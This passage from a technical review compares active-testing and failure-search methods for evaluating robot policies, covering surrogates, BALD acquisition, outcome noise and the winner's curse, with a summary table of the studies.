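Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested π0, a pretrained flow policy, on a UR5e arm. They fine-tuned it for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera viewpoints. Excluding positions that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap left 804 configurations for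 each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. They ran each configuration once, which took about a minute, and scored the robot's progress in half-point steps. In the cup task, touching the rim earned 1.5 points and success earned 3.

They then replayed these recordings to compare ways of choosing 100 trials. Each search started with 30 random configurations, and a surrogate and an acquisition rule chose the rest to help predict the score for every configuration. The surrogates included Gaussian processes, a mixture density network and a *deep ensemble* (here, four neural networks trained from different starting points).

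The best combination was the deep ensemble with *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD). This rule favours configurations where the networks disagree. For pass/fail outcomes, if M networks predict failure probabilities p₁ to p_M with an average of p̄, the score is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where H(p) is the uncertainty of one verdict in bits. If every network predicts 50 per cent, the score is zero. If half predict 5 per cent and half predict 95 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent but the score is 0.71 bits. The rule therefore passes over configurations that are merely noisy, provided the networks have learned how noisy they are.

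Active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the lowest prediction error that random testing reached in 100 trials. It needed 50 to 65 fewer to match random testing's best log-likelihood, a measure that also rewards accurate uncertainty estimates. Part of this reduction may come from the surrogate model rather than the choice of trials, because random testing always used a Gaussian process as its surrogate.

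Liao and colleagues treat the policy's randomness as negligible. They say the policy behaved consistently when they repeated a configuration, but give no figures for those repeats. The replay relies on the same assumption, because it samples without replacement and each configuration has only one recorded score.

Two of their results suggest some noise. The prediction error levelled off above zero for every method, and a Gaussian process with a minimum noise level of 0.1 improved faster than one without. They name inconsistent grading and policy randomness as possible causes. However, a surrogate too smooth to follow a sharp boundary would leave similar errors, and a minimum noise level could help with those too.

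Noise probably doesn't undermine the saving, because the active and random searches use the same recordings. It also makes improvements look smaller. If single runs vary by 0.3 points and a surrogate halves its error in predicting the mean score from 0.5 to 0.25 points, the measured error falls only from 0.58 to 0.39. The comparison between settings is also fairly reliable, since it averages over many runs. Object position affected the score most, camera viewpoint slightly less and table height least.

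Conclusions about single configurations are less reliable. In a follow-up, Liao and colleagues collected new demonstrations at configurations that had failed during a search, then retrained the policy and retested it. Nearly all of these configurations scored at least as well as before, which the researchers take as confirmation that demonstrations help where they are collected. But because the configurations were chosen for having failed, many could improve on a second run even without retraining, an effect known as the winner's curse.

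This bias doesn't affect the average gain over all 108 configurations in the cup experiment, which was 0.61 points. Collecting demonstrations where the surrogate confidently predicted failure gained 0.45 points. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points or more, chance alone could explain the difference between the two gains.

### What one outcome per configuration can reveal

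A single verdict for each configuration gives an estimate of the average failure probability, R, but can't separate the two variances in the earlier formula for repeats, B between configurations and W between runs of one configuration. It gives only their sum:

$$R(1-R) = B + W$$

Suppose 30 per cent of runs fail, so the total is 0.21. If each configuration always gives the same result, B is 0.21 and W is zero. If each configuration fails 30 per cent of the time, B is zero and W is 0.21.

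If failures cluster in one region, the failure probability p(x) is probably higher there, and a surrogate can estimate the local average. But the surrogate can't reliably tell a sharp boundary from erratic behaviour.

Running some configurations a second time would show whether the randomness is negligible. Two runs of the same configuration disagree with probability 2p(1−p), so the average rate of disagreement is 2W. Rerunning 50 configurations would have taken Liao and colleagues about an hour. When Cowling retested π0.5, a later version of the policy, 40 of 100 results changed, so W was about 0.20, out of a total variance of about 0.24. Cowling used a cheaper arm and a different task, so the figure may not apply to the UR5e, but it shows why negligible randomness shouldn't be assumed without data.

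### Three runs of each task

Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, treat a policy's results on a task as a distribution. They estimate this distribution for every combination of policy and task, and run each selected combination three times. They chose three runs after preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

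Their surrogate is a small neural network. It receives a label for the policy and a numerical summary of the task's written description, with extra weight on the verbs. For pass/fail results it predicts a success probability. For continuous results it predicts a mixture of two bell curves, because robots often either fail completely or achieve at least part of the task. Switching off random parts of the network produces ten different predictions, from which the program calculates the BALD score I. It then allows for the cost of changing tasks:

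$$\text{score} = \frac{I}{1 + \lambda\, c_{\text{switch}}}$$

Each run costs 0.5 units, changing the task adds at most 2, and changing the robot adds 3. With λ at 1 and a switching cost of 1, a new task has to be twice as informative as the current one to justify switching. Similarly, the earlier formula for repeats gives more runs per scenario when the switching cost is high.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method by replaying existing results. Two sets came from evaluations of the robot policies HAMSTER (81 tasks, five policies) and OpenVLA (29 tasks, four policies). The others came from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks, on which they tested ten policies and 11 saved versions of another policy. The MetaWorld data has many runs of each combination of policy and task (100 according to the main text, 50 according to the appendix). The HAMSTER data has only one run of each, so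 they had to assume a fixed spread around its result. The HAMSTER results therefore can't show whether the surrogate learned the real outcome noise.

The method was clearly better than random selection at estimating the average result of each combination, but only marginally better at predicting the full distribution. A good estimate of the average is enough for pass/fail results, where the average is the success probability, but it is little help in judging how often the policy fails when results are continuous, as scenarios A and B showed.

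A whole task is also a coarse scenario, so its success rate wouldn't reveal that a policy often fails in one corner of the table. Anwar and colleagues add that finding the worst tasks would need a different acquisition rule.

### Higher failure rates in simulation

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) searched directly for failures in four policies on a simulated task of picking up an object. They varied which of seven objects the robot had to pick up, as well as the object's position and orientation. Each search ran 200 scenes, once each. The surrogate was either a decision tree or a random forest, which averages many trees.

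One version of the search sorts candidate scenes by their distance from those already run, then runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. Another picks the scene with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,\hat p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,d(x), \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\; i/200)$$

where p̂(x) is the predicted failure probability, d(x) is the distance to the nearest earlier scene, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and i is the number of the current scene. The search therefore starts by exploring and gradually relies more on the surrogate. The table gives the median percentage of scenes that failed.

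| Policy | Random scenes | Widely spaced scenes | Best search with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Kanwal and colleagues repeated every search ten times, but they don't report rerunning any individual scene. The higher failure rates are still convincing. The search chooses each scene before seeing its result, so the failure rate over a search is a fair estimate of the average p(x) of the chosen scenes. If all scenes were equally risky, no search could raise that average.

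High failure rates also leave little room for lucky failures. For GR00T-N1.6, the best search failed in about 131 of 200 scenes. Even if as many scenes as possible had a failure probability of 5 per cent and the rest always failed, the 5 per cent scenes would account for only about four of those failures. On fresh rollouts, the scenes that failed would fail at an average rate of

$$\frac{\text{mean of } p(x)^2}{\text{mean of } p(x)}$$

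which can't be lower than the mean of p(x), here about 65 per cent. A reliable policy gives no such protection. If only 1 per cent of runs fail, every failure could come from a scene that fails 1 per cent of the time.

The measures of variety depend more on chance. One counts an object as covered if the policy failed with it at least once. With about 29 scenes per object, an object the policy drops 5 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of being counted as covered.

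### Sampling near a 50 per cent success rate

*ROBOGATE* instead aims to map the boundary between success and failure. Its adaptive search tests a scripted controller rather than a learned policy. The first stage spreads 10,000 runs of a Franka arm evenly over the eight settings. The program then divides the range of each of the five continuous settings into ten bins and keeps the bins with a success rate of 30 to 70 per cent. The second stage puts another 10,000 runs in the region where the kept ranges overlap.

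Each bin's success rate is an average over the seven other settings. A bin with a 50 per cent success rate may therefore contain only a mix of scenarios that always pass and scenarios that always fail. The second stage found fewer failures than the first (3,615 compared with 6,668) because it avoided the regions where the arm nearly always failed.

With the extra data, the *AUC* of a simple risk model rose from 0.754 to 0.780. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen pass. The increase is weak evidence for the adaptive search. The mix of scenarios changed along with the training data, and *ROBOGATE* gives the same 0.754 for both 10,000 and 20,000 evenly spread runs.

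The paper attributes the modest AUC to variation between runs with identical settings. But it reports only one run per setting and no reruns of failures, so the cause could equally be a risk model too simple to capture the pattern. The paper also says that fixed seeds make its results deterministic. Outcomes could still vary between runs if each run uses different random draws from the same seeded sequence, but the paper doesn't measure this variation.

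Noise matters less in a separate test, in which seven learned policies each failed all 68 of *ROBOGATE*'s industrial scenarios. For a policy with no successes in 68 independent runs, the exact 95 per cent interval for the average success rate is 0 to 5.3 per cent. Bad luck can't explain these failures, but a fault in how the policies connect to the simulator might. The scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, which shows that they are solvable but is weaker evidence that the camera images and action conversion worked properly for the neural networks.

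### A few runs on hardware

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) limited themselves to 20 hardware runs of a diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and 30 of a small racing car. They varied two parameters in each case. They first searched for failures in a simplified simulator, then tested settings that still looked safe on hardware and fitted a Gaussian process to the results. They do not report repeating any setting.

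The block-pushing predictions were checked against 20 random hardware runs. The reported percentages imply that the surrogate predicted eight of nine failures, while one trained only on simulation predicted one. The improvement is credible even though each case was run only once, because the simulator ignored the limits of the arm's workspace, and failures caused by those limits should recur nearly every time.

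Their handling of simulated noise is less suitable for flaky scenarios, because they count a setting as a noise-induced failure only if it fails at every noise level they try. With ten noise levels, a setting that failed 80 per cent of the time at each would qualify only about 11 per cent of the time. If it didn't qualify and also passed without noise, it would stay among the settings that looked safe, and a single hardware run might be the only chance to reveal the failure.

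Members of the same group later added feedback from a human expert (Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*). The feedback helps build a Bayesian surrogate, which guides a search for different kinds of failure. The project page shows one block-pushing failure caused by the training data and another caused by the arm's joint limits. Knowing the cause helps a tester judge whether a failure will recur, but not how often. Neither the abstract nor the project page gives the number of runs per scenario or mentions reruns.

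The most recent of the three, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), explicitly allows for varying outcomes. It combines a few runs of the system under test with many runs of a stand-in that is easier to run, such as a simulator. A surrogate model predicts the tested system's results near a candidate scenario, and the stand-in's results correct that estimate to the extent that the two sets of results are correlated. The search then favours high predicted risk in parts of the scenario space that it hasn't covered. It found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives in tests that included a simulated arm and a four-legged robot.

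However, they define a failure as a scenario whose mean safety score crosses a threshold, so a scenario with a good mean doesn't count even if the robot occasionally fails in it. Their algorithm also records one resource-intensive test result per chosen scenario, and one bad score doesn't show that the mean is bad.

### Failure rates for individual scenarios

In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) train a reinforcement learning agent to choose changes to a simulated scene, such as making the cube red or the table green, that cause a robot policy to fail. The "failure probability" they report for each change is the probability that the agent chooses it, not a measure of how often the policy fails after that change. The probabilities for all the changes therefore add up to 1.

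With 20 equally harmful changes, each would get a figure of 5 per cent, whether the policy failed every time or once in a thousand runs. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low figure doesn't necessarily mean a low probability of failure. But they also say, incorrectly, that the figure can be read as the probability of failure in that environment.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) divides repeated runs between scenarios, but for a software agent instead of a robot. It replays 824 recorded trials in which a language model uses software tools while talking to a simulated user. The adaptive strategies gave fewer runs to the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recordings, while uniform testing treated every scenario alike. The replay favours this behaviour because a scenario with only recorded passes can never fail in it, so a strategy is not penalised for abandoning a scenario whose rare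 failures were not recorded.

| Study | System tested | Runs per scenario | Surrogate | How it chooses the next run | Main result | Effect of outcome noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | π0 on a real arm | 1 | Several, best was a deep ensemble | Several rules, best was BALD | 20–40 of 100 trials saved | Saving probably holds, single configurations uncertain |
| Anwar and colleagues | Many policies and tasks | 3 per selection | Neural network predicting a distribution | BALD, adjusted for switching cost | Better estimates of means | Modelled, but assumed for HAMSTER |
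| Kanwal and colleagues | Four policies in simulation | 1 | Decision tree or random forest | Predicted failure and distance | Failure rate up by 2 to 30 points | Rates hold, variety less certain |
| *ROBOGATE* | Scripted controller in simulation | 1 | Success rates in bins | Bins with 30–70% success | AUC from 0.754 to 0.780 | Can't be separated from model error |
| Parashar and colleagues, 2024 | Diffusion policy on an arm, racing car | 1 on hardware | Gaussian process | Distant settings predicted safe | 8 of 9 block-pushing failures predicted | Holds for lasting causes |
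| Parashar and colleagues, 2025 | Diffusion policy on an arm, object detector | Not in the abstract | Bayesian, with expert feedback | Active learning for variety | Failures with different causes | Depends on reruns |
| Parashar and colleagues, 2026 | Robot arm, four-legged robot, driving | 1 of the target system | Neural network corrected by cheap runs | High predicted risk in new areas | Up to twice as many failures | Mean can hide occasional failures |

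### Noise-aware against noise-blind search

None of these studies tests whether a search that allows for outcome noise finds more high-p(x) scenarios on a robot than one that ignores it. The noise-floor experiment by Liao and colleagues comes closest. It compares how well versions of one surrogate predict scores on a single task, using recordings with one outcome per configuration, but it doesn't measure which failures they find.

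Of the earlier experiments, the comparison by Amini and colleagues used driving simulators and unequal budgets, and Kuindersma and colleagues were choosing controller settings.

A tester could compare searches on equal budgets, without new runs, by replaying the MetaWorld recordings that Anwar and colleagues used. Each combination has at least 50 recorded outcomes, so repeating a test can give a different result, and the tester could set some outcomes aside for confirmation. But each scenario would be a whole task, so the comparison wouldn't show which search is better at finding a part of the table where the policy does badly.
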